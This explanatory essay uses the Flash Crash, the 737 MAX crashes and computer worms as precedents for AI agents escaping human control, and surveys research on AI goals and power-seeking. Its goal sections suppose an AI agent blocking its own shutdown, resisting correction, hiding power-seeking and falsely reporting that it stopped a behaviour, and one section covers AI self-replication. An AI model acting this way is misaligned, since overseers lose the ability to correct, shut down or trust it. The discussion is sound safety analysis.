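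High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than a few thousand at once, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they resold about 2,000, and the price fell about 3 per cent. Trading volume rose, and the selling program sold faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7 per cent. Buyers' standing orders were down to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

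At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to rise. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange and had an interest in praising its own safeguard, attributed the recovery to the pause, which gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The selling program kept following the same rule until about 2:51, selling as the price rose.

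Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many firms had built their programs to stop when prices moved too far and hand the decisions back to people, who then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about. Many withdrew from the market. Some went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares. The only offers left for some shares were placeholders at absurd prices that nobody had expected to be used, so investors sold shares for a penny each or bought them for $100,000 each. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

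The fund company had delegated the pace of its sale to a program, and other firms had delegated their buying and selling to programs. Someone at the fund company could have stopped its program at any time, but the fall took only 13 minutes from the start of the sale, the worst of it took 15 seconds, and no trader could see what all the programs were doing together. The whole sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, when the company combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

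The high-frequency traders got much of the blame. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, examined records of each E-Mini trade over four days and concluded that these firms made the crash worse but did not cause it. Their programs were much more likely than ordinary market makers to take the last hundred contracts at a price just before it moved, which sped up the fall. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. According to Encyclopedia.pub, just before the crash he had placed thousands of E-Mini orders that he planned to cancel, so that other traders and their programs would react to them. He later pleaded guilty. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed, but he was the one who intended to deceive, and the programs had no defence against it.

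The regulators' main remedy was the circuit breaker, an automatic halt when a price moves too far too fast. Chilton had asked for "deep breath mechanisms" in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. Market-wide halts already existed, but their thresholds were too wide for the crash to trigger them. The SEC and the exchanges added halts for single shares, initially for five minutes whenever a large company's share moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Regulators also banned the placeholder prices. Halting trade gives people time to diagnose the trouble, but it also removes prices they need for the diagnosis. On 24 August 2015 exchanges halted individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times, and with so many halted, traders struggled to work out what the funds that held them were worth.

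### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it handle differently when the nose pointed too high. Creedy (2019) explains in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software meant to make the MAX handle like its predecessors. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS automatically tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

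Boeing first allowed MCAS to move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During testing, engineers raised this to 2.5 degrees, so two uncorrected activations could move the tail close to its limit. The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If a pilot moved the tail back with a thumb switch, MCAS stopped, waited five seconds, and started again if the sensor reading was still high.

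On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. From take-off at Jakarta, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and other alerts showed that his speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than twenty times. He then handed the controls to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the plane dived into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died.

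The pilots could have permanently overridden the software by using two switches between their seats to cut the power to the motor that moves the tail. The crew of the same plane had done this the evening before, when the same fault appeared. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that that crew's defect report was incomplete and that nobody fixed the fault. Boeing's manuals for pilots also did not mention MCAS. Euronews (2019) reported the investigators' conclusion that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly when it malfunctioned.

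Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem as one they had trained for and deal with it within seconds. In one of its simulator tests, a pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The pilots on the Lion Air flight had about ten minutes after the flaps came up, but they spent much of that time trying to keep the nose up and reading the wrong checklist. They ran out of time to diagnose the problem, though acting on a diagnosis would have taken only a second or two.

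After the accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration told pilots to use the two switches. It let the planes keep flying, although its own analysis that December suggested there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody changed the software. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 just after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew used the switches, but the engines were still at take-off power, and at that speed the force of the air on the tail made it too hard to move back with the hand wheel. They turned the electric power to the motor back on, apparently so that it could help, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The plane crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

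Investigators disagreed about how much of this to blame on the crew. According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian report named MCAS activation as the only probable cause. American investigators at the NTSB (2023) thought the report paid too little attention to human performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* records that some of those involved thought the pilots' performance mattered even more than the design. The criticism has some basis, because the crew left the engines at high power. But the override worked only below a certain speed, and only if the pilots had correctly sorted out several contradictory alarms, so they had much less control than the switches seemed to give them.

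Regulators around the world grounded the plane for about 20 months. Boeing changed the software so that it activates only if both sensors agree, only once for each faulty reading, and never so strongly that the pilot cannot overcome it by pulling on the column. It also rewrote the manuals and training. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the plane, another case of delegating decisions without enough checks. In December 2020 Congress tightened that arrangement and required manufacturers to tell the regulator about systems like MCAS.

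### What happened when people stepped in

The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". That fairly describes the job of someone who supervises an AI agent by approving its actions. The agent may work for hours without needing anything and then present a problem with little context and little time to respond. If it deletes a thousand files before anyone reads its log, the files are lost whether or not it has goals of its own. The two accidents are good precedents for this kind of failure, and sensible responses include pauses, limits on what a machine can do at one time, and training for the people in charge.

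In these accidents, the software followed its rule when conditions allowed and had no effect when they did not, so the accidents are not precedents for a system that pursues a different result from the one its operators want. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, the pilots cut the power to the tail motor, and MCAS had no further effect on that flight. The software did not try to restore the power or push the nose down by some other means. When the exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini, the selling program did not switch to another market.

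Feng and colleagues suggest that a misaligned agent could notice when its user has stopped paying attention and gradually talk the user into approving riskier actions. MCAS overwhelmed two crews, but it had no representation of the pilots, so it could not exploit their confusion.

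## What it is for a system to have goals, and goals of its own

Watt's governor closes the steam valve whenever the engine runs too fast. Whether it has the goal of keeping a steady speed depends on what counts as having a goal, which engineers and philosophers disagree about. Four systems are useful for testing their definitions: a ball rolling downhill, a thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above it, a chess program that looks many moves ahead, and an AI agent whose user wants the cheapest train to York.

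### Steering by error

The modern discussion grew out of work on anti-aircraft fire during the Second World War. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes how the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device to predict where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then asked what makes behaviour purposeful. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that an observer can interpret as directed towards some final condition. It adds that such behaviour generally depends on negative feedback, in which the machine or animal registers how far it is from the goal and acts to reduce the error. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has a purpose in this sense, but a clock does not, even though its maker had one, because its hands are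 not heading for any particular position.

Thermostats and governors qualify as purposeful. So do the AI agent, which reads an error message from the railway's website and tries again, and the chess program, which adjusts to each reply from its opponent. The chess program also predicts, which Rosenblueth and colleagues considered a more advanced kind of purpose. A cat predicts when it runs to where the mouse is about to be, whereas an amoeba just follows whatever attracts it. The ball doesn't qualify because its behaviour is passive, meaning that all its energy comes from outside. But they also class a soaring bird as passive, since the air holds it up, even though a buzzard circling over a field plainly has a goal.

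If feedback is enough for a system to have a goal, then steam engines have had goals since 1788 and premise 1 of the argument about AI is false. Few people on either side would accept such an easy refutation, so the goals that matter for the argument must involve more than correcting errors.

### Goals as a way of predicting

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues explain in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). He called this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance.

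Hardly anyone could predict a strong chess program's moves from its code, but anyone who assumes that it is trying to win will expect it to take an undefended queen. A user who knows that an AI agent is looking for cheap trains can guess most of what it will do, and would learn little from a printout of its parameters. Saying that a thermostat wants the room at 19 degrees also predicts what it will do, but a sketch of the wiring does so just as well. Saying that a ball rolling downhill wants to be lower adds nothing to the law of gravity, and wrongly predicts that the ball won't stop in a hollow halfway down.

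On this view, a system's goals depend partly on what else the observer knows. Someone who could run the chess program's code in their head would not need to mention winning.

### Acting differently when the effects are different

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The definition is intended to be testable by experiment. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

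Their example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. It reaches the square it chooses three times out of four and otherwise slips into the opposite one. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left with probability 0.30. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the two numbers change places, and a mouse that has noticed will go left. It should also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side. A mouse that knows all this and still goes right was not after the cheese, however much of it it has eaten.

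The ball fails the test because it would roll into the valley whatever was there. The thermostat also fails. If an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They take the same view of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The parameters stop changing once training ends, so the training process adapts to new consequences but the finished program generally does not. A chess program that searches through possible moves can adapt after it is built. If the rules change so that a player wins by losing every piece, and the program is given the new rules, its search will find different moves.

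AI agents are harder to classify. The model's parameters are usually frozen, but the results of its actions are added to the text it works from. If the button that used to book a ticket now cancels one, an agent that reads the confirmation will probably stop pressing it. It can adapt within a single task, without retraining or help from a designer, so it is more like the mouse than the thermostat.

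### Putting a number on it

Kenton and colleagues' test gives only a yes or a no. MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start with a guess about what the system is after, written as a utility function that gives each outcome a value. Then they model how something with that aim would behave at every level of skill, assuming nothing else about it, so that its choices are otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, the models all have the form

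*P*(*d*) ∝ exp(*β* × *U*(*d*))

where *U*(*d*) is the expected value of option *d* and *β* represents skill. At *β* = 0 the model picks at random, and as *β* grows it picks the best option more and more reliably. The score compares the best of these models with random guessing. If there are *n* options,

MEG = max over *β* of the average of [log *P*(choice) − log(1/*n*)]

where the average is over the choices that the system really makes. For a series of choices, the terms add up.

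Suppose a system picks the rewarded one of two options 80 per cent of the time, and a reward is worth +1 and a miss −1. The best model also picks the rewarded option with probability 0.8, which takes a *β* of ln 2. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − log₂ ½ ≈ −0.72 + 1 = 0.28 bits

In other words, it is 1 bit minus the entropy of the split (0.8, 0.2). A system that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always finds the reward scores 1. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their version of the example comes to 0.19 out of a possible 0.69. A system that always misses the reward also scores 1, because missing it every time is as unlikely to happen by chance as finding it every time. They suggest adding a minus sign for anyone who finds this odd.

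A system with more options can get a higher score. A thermostat choosing between on and off can get at most 1 bit per decision, while a chess program with 32 legal moves can get up to 5. But the ball can match the thermostat if left and right count as its options and low ground as its aim. A ball that always rolls downhill then scores the full bit, as does a mouse that always finds the cheese. The formula works only if someone has already chosen sensible things to count as decisions and outcomes, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on this choice. Any system that always reacts to the same situation in the same way gets a perfect score if its supposed aim is simply to do what it does, so they see little point in scoring a language model on the text it produces.

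Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of this kind can be objective. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and in a maze with one piece of cheese all three goals predict the same route. With two mice, each may be guessing what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. The ambiguity about a mouse's goal matters for AI too, because a coding agent that is trying to write good code and one that is trying to pass the tests look alike until a test is faulty. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes one way to narrow the possibilities, which is to change the agent's surroundings, see what it still pursues, and examine the model's internal representations.

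### The case that AI is no agent at all

Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, sets a much higher standard. Her *AI is not an agent* (2025) responds to Harari, who told *The Daily Show* that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". On her humanist account, agents act with intentionality, forethought, "self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity". The psychologist Albert Bandura used a very similar list, in which self-reactiveness means regulating one's conduct by one's own standards and self-reflection means examining one's own thoughts and motives. Margaryan thinks machines cannot currently do these things, so the thermostat, the chess program and the AI agent are all tools for people's purposes.

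She also objects on political grounds that talk of machines as rivals takes agency away from ordinary people and in practice gives it to whoever designs and controls the machines. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, quoted in Willison (2025), also rejects the comparison with human agents. She calls language models "cultural technologies", like print and libraries, because they let people use what others have created. That describes a chatbot better than an agent with a credit card, which can buy things as print and libraries cannot.

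Margaryan's short essay does not discuss the four features separately. Forethought is the hardest to deny to machines, because a chess program examines the consequences of an enormous number of moves before it makes one. Self-reflection is easier to deny them, though it is also harder to test for.

People who worry about AI usually reply that the risk depends on what a system does, not on its inner life; a homing torpedo, for example, can sink a ship without reflecting on anything. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, accordingly define a system's goals by its behaviour, without requiring that it internally represent a goal or desire to reach it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) mentions the similar view that a capable system which acts as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes, whatever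 happens inside it.

This is a good answer to the demand for self-reflection, but the inside of the system still matters. Safety depends on what the system will do in new situations, and its past behaviour may fit several goals that would lead to different behaviour later. Suppose two models resist being shut down, one because the prompt reads like the opening of a science-fiction story and the other because shutdown would spoil its plan. Rewording the prompt stops only the first. To tell them apart before something goes wrong, researchers need to know about the mechanism, though not about whether the model is conscious. MacDermott and colleagues concede that looking inside a network might reveal its goals more reliably than their own measure does, but they thought in 2024 that the methods for doing so were still at an early stage.

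### Four kinds of goal

Even people who agree that an AI agent has goals may mean different things by it. The agent booking a train to York could have goals of four kinds:

- **A goal that a person gave it.** The user asked for the cheapest ticket.
- **A sub-goal that it adopts on the way.** It needs the user's card number, so it looks for that.
- **A goal that it acquired by accident in training.** The cheapest trains in its training examples all left before seven, and it learned to book early trains.
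- **A goal that it holds against its operators' wishes.** The company that runs it tells it to stop favouring early trains, and it continues while reporting that it has stopped.

The last kind concerns what the agent does when people object, while the others concern where the goal came from, so a single goal can belong to two of them. The preference for early trains, for example, starts by accident, and the agent later keeps pursuing it despite people's objections.

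### Sub-goals that help with almost anything

Instrumental convergence, the idea behind Carlsmith's worry about power, is about sub-goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a standard statement of it in 2012, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's shorter version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

Alexander Turner and colleagues published a mathematical version in 2021. They defined the power of a state *s* as how well an agent can do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

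Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V**(*s*) is the total reward that the best possible plan would collect from *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. E is the average over reward functions. They proved that states with more options have at least as much power as states with fewer under most reward functions, where "most" is defined precisely by shuffling the rewards among the states.

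Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The highest reward falls on shutdown in 6 of them and on another state in 18, so three quarters of the possible reward functions favour staying on. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that an AI cleverer than its makers would probably prepare for their attempts to turn it off.

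Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this proves much less than the argument for catastrophe requires. An agent may not seek power even if power would help it reach its goals, and if it does seek power, it may not seek enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

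He also objects that the counting argument can be reversed by replacing the single shutdown state with many harmless ones, in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. With ten such states in the small example, 10 out of every 13 reward functions would favour counting sheep. Either engineers can make agents safe by adding enough of these states, or a sophisticated agent would realise that the ten states are much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what agents want. Developers do not pick an agent's goals by shuffling rewards anyway, so what most shuffled versions favour is little evidence about the agent they end up with.

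Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He finds "an element of truth" in the idea, but thinks it may predict little unless we know something about the agent's final goals, because otherwise there may be no way to say which of the agent's options brings more power. The idea predicts more about an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

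Another objection is that humans seek power because evolution rewarded it, and AI has no such history. Carlsmith replies that the simple form of this objection ignores the argument, which depends on power being useful, not on evolutionary history. He takes more seriously a stronger version, which says that humans evolved without anyone trying to stop them from seeking power, and that developers who do try this with AI may find it fairly easy. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that power often helps an agent get results that earn rewards, so penalising power-seeking whenever someone notices it may teach the agent to hide it.

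Despite these objections, we can still make the modest prediction that an agent with a long task and some understanding of its own situation will often have a reason to keep running and to keep its passwords. Theorems about average reward functions can't establish how that reason weighs against everything else the agent has learned, so researchers have to test it by experiment.

### Goals that nobody meant to teach

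Developers sometimes reward the wrong thing. Thorstad cites an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes but was rewarded for having few dry ones in view, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. In goal misgeneralisation, developers reward the right thing but the system still learns to pursue something else.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, but in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In another game, the agent earned rewards by using keys to open chests. Each key could be used only once, and keys were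 scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent usually collected every key before it opened the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

This can happen only if the training is varied enough to teach a real skill and some other goal earns nearly the same reward during training. Shah and colleagues show how the result differs from incompetence. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of skill. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed the bot expertly and kept collecting penalties, although it could see them. They found a milder case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten examples of sums with two unknowns each and then asked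 it for 6 + 2. It replied, "What's 6?", although this sum had no unknowns.

It is often unclear what an agent's goal is. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments to test whether their agent was trying to reach the wall at the end of the level or just to move right, and the results favoured "move right". They also found that the part of the program that estimates future rewards had learned a different substitute goal from the part that chooses the moves, so the agent as a whole may not have had a single goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* adds that in realistic settings a wrong goal often makes a system perform badly, and developers are unlikely to release a system that performs badly.

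The problem can also be easy to fix. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to seek the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a training method in which an agent learned to seek the coin after practising on the changed levels, without any information about rewards there. Both remedies require developers to guess, or to come across, the kind of situation in which the intended goal and the learned goal lead to different behaviour.

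Thorstad objects that many of the examples depend on very simple systems, and that none shows an error nearly severe enough to cause a catastrophe. A modern language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake, and GPT-4o rejected the idea when he put it to the model. His point about severity holds for the published experiments, but the conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence, because a system can describe the right goal and still pursue another. The problem does not disappear in larger systems, either. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) connects it with the finding that further training a language model on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, can make it misbehave across many unrelated ones.

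### The kind that premise 2 needs

Premise 2 is that advanced AI may pursue goals of its own, meaning goals that it holds against its operators' wishes and that no person gave it. An agent that empties bank accounts because a thief told it to acts against the bank's wishes, but its goal came from the thief, so it is still the thief's tool.

Sub-goals are a borderline case of a system having goals of its own. Suppose an agent blocks its own shutdown so that it can finish a report. Nobody asked it to stay on, and it is resisting the people who run it, which is enough to satisfy the premise. But the sub-goal depends on the task, and may disappear if someone cancels the report. A goal that the agent acquired by accident in training would not depend on any user's request, so cancelling the task would not remove it.

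The CoinRun agent does not satisfy the premise, although nobody gave it the goal of running to the right. It acted against its developers' wishes only in that they had hoped for something else. It could not know what they wanted, and it did nothing to make retraining harder.

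## Programs that copy themselves, from the Morris worm to AI agents

Developers can retrain or delete a game-playing agent that exists only on their own computers. If a program has copies on machines they don't control, changing the original doesn't affect those copies, which would make a misaligned agent much harder to correct. But programs without goals can copy themselves too, and they have been spreading out of control since the 1980s.

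*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, defines a computer worm as a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human input. A chain letter, by contrast, needs somebody to write out every copy.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could copy itself. The machine first follows a plan of itself to build a second machine, then copies the plan and puts the copy inside the new machine. Because the plan is copied separately, it doesn't have to include a plan of itself, which would have to include another plan, and so on forever. The machine doesn't need to want to reproduce. Biologists later found that living cells use DNA in much the same way, both as instructions and as something to copy.

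### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which helped to hide its origin. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) puts the release at some time after 5 p.m., while *The Morris Worm*, the FBI's thirty-year retrospective, puts it at about 8.30 p.m.

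Accounts of Morris's purpose also differ. According to This Day in Tech History's *Morris Worm Tunnels Through Internet*, he wanted to count the computers on the internet. The court that heard his appeal said he wanted to demonstrate how weak the security of computer networks was. *The first Internet worm (1988)*, a university teaching case, says he "meant no harm" and was experimenting with what was possible. Whichever account is right, the worm was supposed to spread quietly and leave the machines usable.

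Morris tried to stop copies of his worm from piling up on a machine by making each new copy check whether another was already there and normally quit if it was. He worried that administrators would fake the sign of an existing copy to keep the worm out, so he made the program ignore the sign one time in seven. That was often enough for copies to pile up anyway. He had also expected people to switch their computers off every week or two, which would clear out any accumulated copies.

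Suppose a machine stays on for ten days and other copies try to infect it seven times a day. One extra copy gets in each day, and the machine ends up with about ten, which might be bearable. If they try 700 times a day, it gains a hundred copies a day. Each copy also tries to infect other machines, so the attempts multiply. Morris had badly underestimated how often copies would try to infect the same machine. Machines became very slow or stopped, and a student at Berkeley sent an email that began "We are currently under attack". When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late to help.

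The usual estimate, repeated in the FBI's account, is that the worm hit about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers on the internet within 24 hours. The 60,000 is a credible figure that a researcher had presented to a meeting of internet engineers a few weeks earlier. The 6,000 is much less reliable. Paul Graham, a programmer and friend of Morris, later wrote that he was there when people came up with it, and that they guessed the worm might have reached one machine in ten. The astronomer Clifford Stoll surveyed the network and found about 2,000 infected machines after 15 hours. No one kept a central list of the machines, so the true number could be well below 6,000.

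Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue analyzed the worm and began circulating fixes within a day. Many sites had disconnected from the network for safety, so they did not receive the fixes sent over it. The clean-up cost between $200 and $53,000 per site, according to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*

In January 1990 a jury found Morris guilty under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Most accounts treat his conviction as the first under that law. He received three years' probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000. He argued on appeal that he had not intended to cause damage, but the judges ruled that the law required only that he had intended to enter the computers without permission.

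Within weeks of the attack, the government's research agency DARPA funded the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Administrators had spent the night of 2 November telephoning people they happened to know, and the team gave them a number to call instead.

The Morris worm was out of control, because it did something its author had not chosen and could not stop, but it was not pursuing that result. The machines became unusable because thousands of them were running, at the same time, a rule that Morris had written with a badly chosen number in it. The court could therefore treat the worm as his instrument, and the damage as the result of his using it recklessly.

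### Slammer and the arithmetic of spreading

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 GMT on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed its spread by monitoring unused parts of the internet, where almost any traffic had to come from a worm or something like it. They observed 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and concluded that at least that many had been infected. The worm infected more than nine in ten vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

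The researchers' first report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), gives the initial doubling time as 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. A rough calculation shows where that figure comes from. Each copy of the worm tried about 4,000 internet addresses a second, at random, out of about 4.3 billion. If 75,000 of these belonged to vulnerable machines, a copy would find one every

4,300,000,000 / (4,000 × 75,000) ≈ 14 seconds

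A population in which each member produces another every 14 seconds doubles in 14 × ln 2, or about 10 seconds. This is close to the measured time and would match it if about 88,000 machines had been vulnerable. Moore and colleagues thought the real number might be considerably higher than 75,000.

One copy becomes 75,000 after about 16 doublings, because 2¹⁶ is 65,536. At 8.5 seconds each, this takes a little over two minutes. But growth can't continue at that rate to the end. When half the vulnerable machines already have the worm, half the attempts that reach a vulnerable machine are wasted. The standard way to describe this is the logistic equation,

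d*I*/d*t* = *K* × *I* × (1 − *I*/*N*)

where *I* is the number of infected machines, *N* is the number of vulnerable ones, and *K* is the rate at which each copy makes new ones at the start. While *I* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. As *I* approaches *N*, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and so does growth. On a graph, the result is a stretched S. For Slammer, *K* is ln 2 divided by 8.5 seconds, or about 0.08 per second. Starting from one machine, the equation gives half of the 75,000 after about 2 minutes 18 seconds and nine tenths after about 2 minutes 45.

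*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* reports that the real worm fit the equation well for roughly the first 40 seconds, then fell behind. After about three minutes the worldwide total levelled off at some 55 million attempts a second. That is an average of about 730 for each of the 75,000 machines, down from 4,000 early on. The copies had filled the connections they were using, so each new copy on a network took capacity from the copies already there. Some network equipment also crashed under the load. Because of gaps in monitoring, the researchers could not time the later infections exactly and could say only that most of the spread was over within ten minutes.

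This traffic jam is good evidence that Slammer had no goal of spreading by Kenton and colleagues' test, in which an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. Slammer sent attempts at full speed both in the first minute, when this worked very well, and in the fourth, when it worked badly. It also kept trying addresses for hours after it had run out of new machines to infect, which drew attention to every machine it was on.

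The worm carried no instructions to destroy anything, but its traffic alone disabled some of Bank of America's cash machines and the data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle, and caused airlines to cancel flights. Moore and colleagues thought the effects would have been far worse with a malicious payload or a more popular target. Nobody has found out who wrote the worm.

People reacted quickly by normal standards. Many administrators were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks but didn't limit the number of infections, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. In the inequality for human intervention, *t*(harm) was a few minutes, too short for anyone to notice, diagnose and act. Code Red, a worm of July 2001, had doubled about every 37 minutes, so it would have needed more than eleven hours of unhindered growth to reach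 its 359,000 machines. Administrators who learned of it hours after it started could still protect some machines.

Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months before Slammer exploited it. If nine out of ten vulnerable machines had been patched, 7,500 targets would have remained, and the worm would have taken ten times as long to find each one. Its doubling time would have risen from 8.5 seconds to 85, and the 13 doublings needed to reach 7,500 machines would have taken about 18 minutes. That would still have left little time to respond, since the worm struck at about half past five on a Saturday morning. But each patch also slows the worm's spread to unpatched machines, much as vaccination slows the spread of measles to unvaccinated people.

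### Worms beyond their authors' reach

A worm called Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Security companies and researchers formed a group that took over or blocked most of the internet addresses its creators could have used to send it commands. Microsoft still found Conficker on 1.7 million computers at the end of 2011, although hardly anyone had managed to use it. Like the mines around El Alamein, the copies remained because removing them took a lot of work, and they did not resist removal.

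NotPetya did damage far from its target. It entered Ukrainian companies in June 2017 through a widely used accounting program and made their computers unusable. Many multinational firms had offices in Ukraine, and NotPetya spread through their internal networks to other countries. It crippled the American drug maker Merck and the Danish shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall tens of thousands of computers. It also reached Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, although the American and British governments attributed NotPetya to Russian military intelligence. The White House put the total cost at about $10 billion.

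In 2016, Mirai built a botnet (a network of hijacked machines under one controller) from home routers and internet-connected cameras. Its operators used it to flood Sony's PlayStation Network with traffic. According to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, they also attacked Dyn, a company that directed visitors to many websites, and Amazon, PayPal and Twitter went offline for many users in the United States and Europe.

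In each case, people chose to release a self-copying program and then lost control of how far it spread or how long it lasted. Carlsmith's contrast between AI and damage that "remains passive" is too simple for these programs. A worm does not plan, but it is not passive like radioactive dust either, because it is programmed to search for new machines. Any safeguard that worked against worms has therefore already worked against a hazard that actively spreads.

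### How people learned to live with worms

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, draw an encouraging lesson from this history in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Worms were a new kind of attack and did billions of dollars' worth of damage, but governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Software companies improved their operating systems and browsers, tested their code automatically, paid outsiders who reported flaws, and got better at distributing patches. These measures built what Kapoor and Narayanan call resilience, a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, which protects a computer wherever the attack comes from.

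They add that a frightening new ability can end up helping defenders more than attackers. Automatic tools that anyone can download have for years found software flaws on a scale no human can match. Software makers made better use of these tools than attackers did because they had better access to their own programs.

The history of Windows offers some support for the argument. In 2004 Microsoft released an update that turned on a firewall by default, and Windows increasingly installed patches without waiting for the user. Owners who had been too busy to make these decisions no longer had to make most of them. Worms that spread across the whole internet in minutes became rare afterwards.

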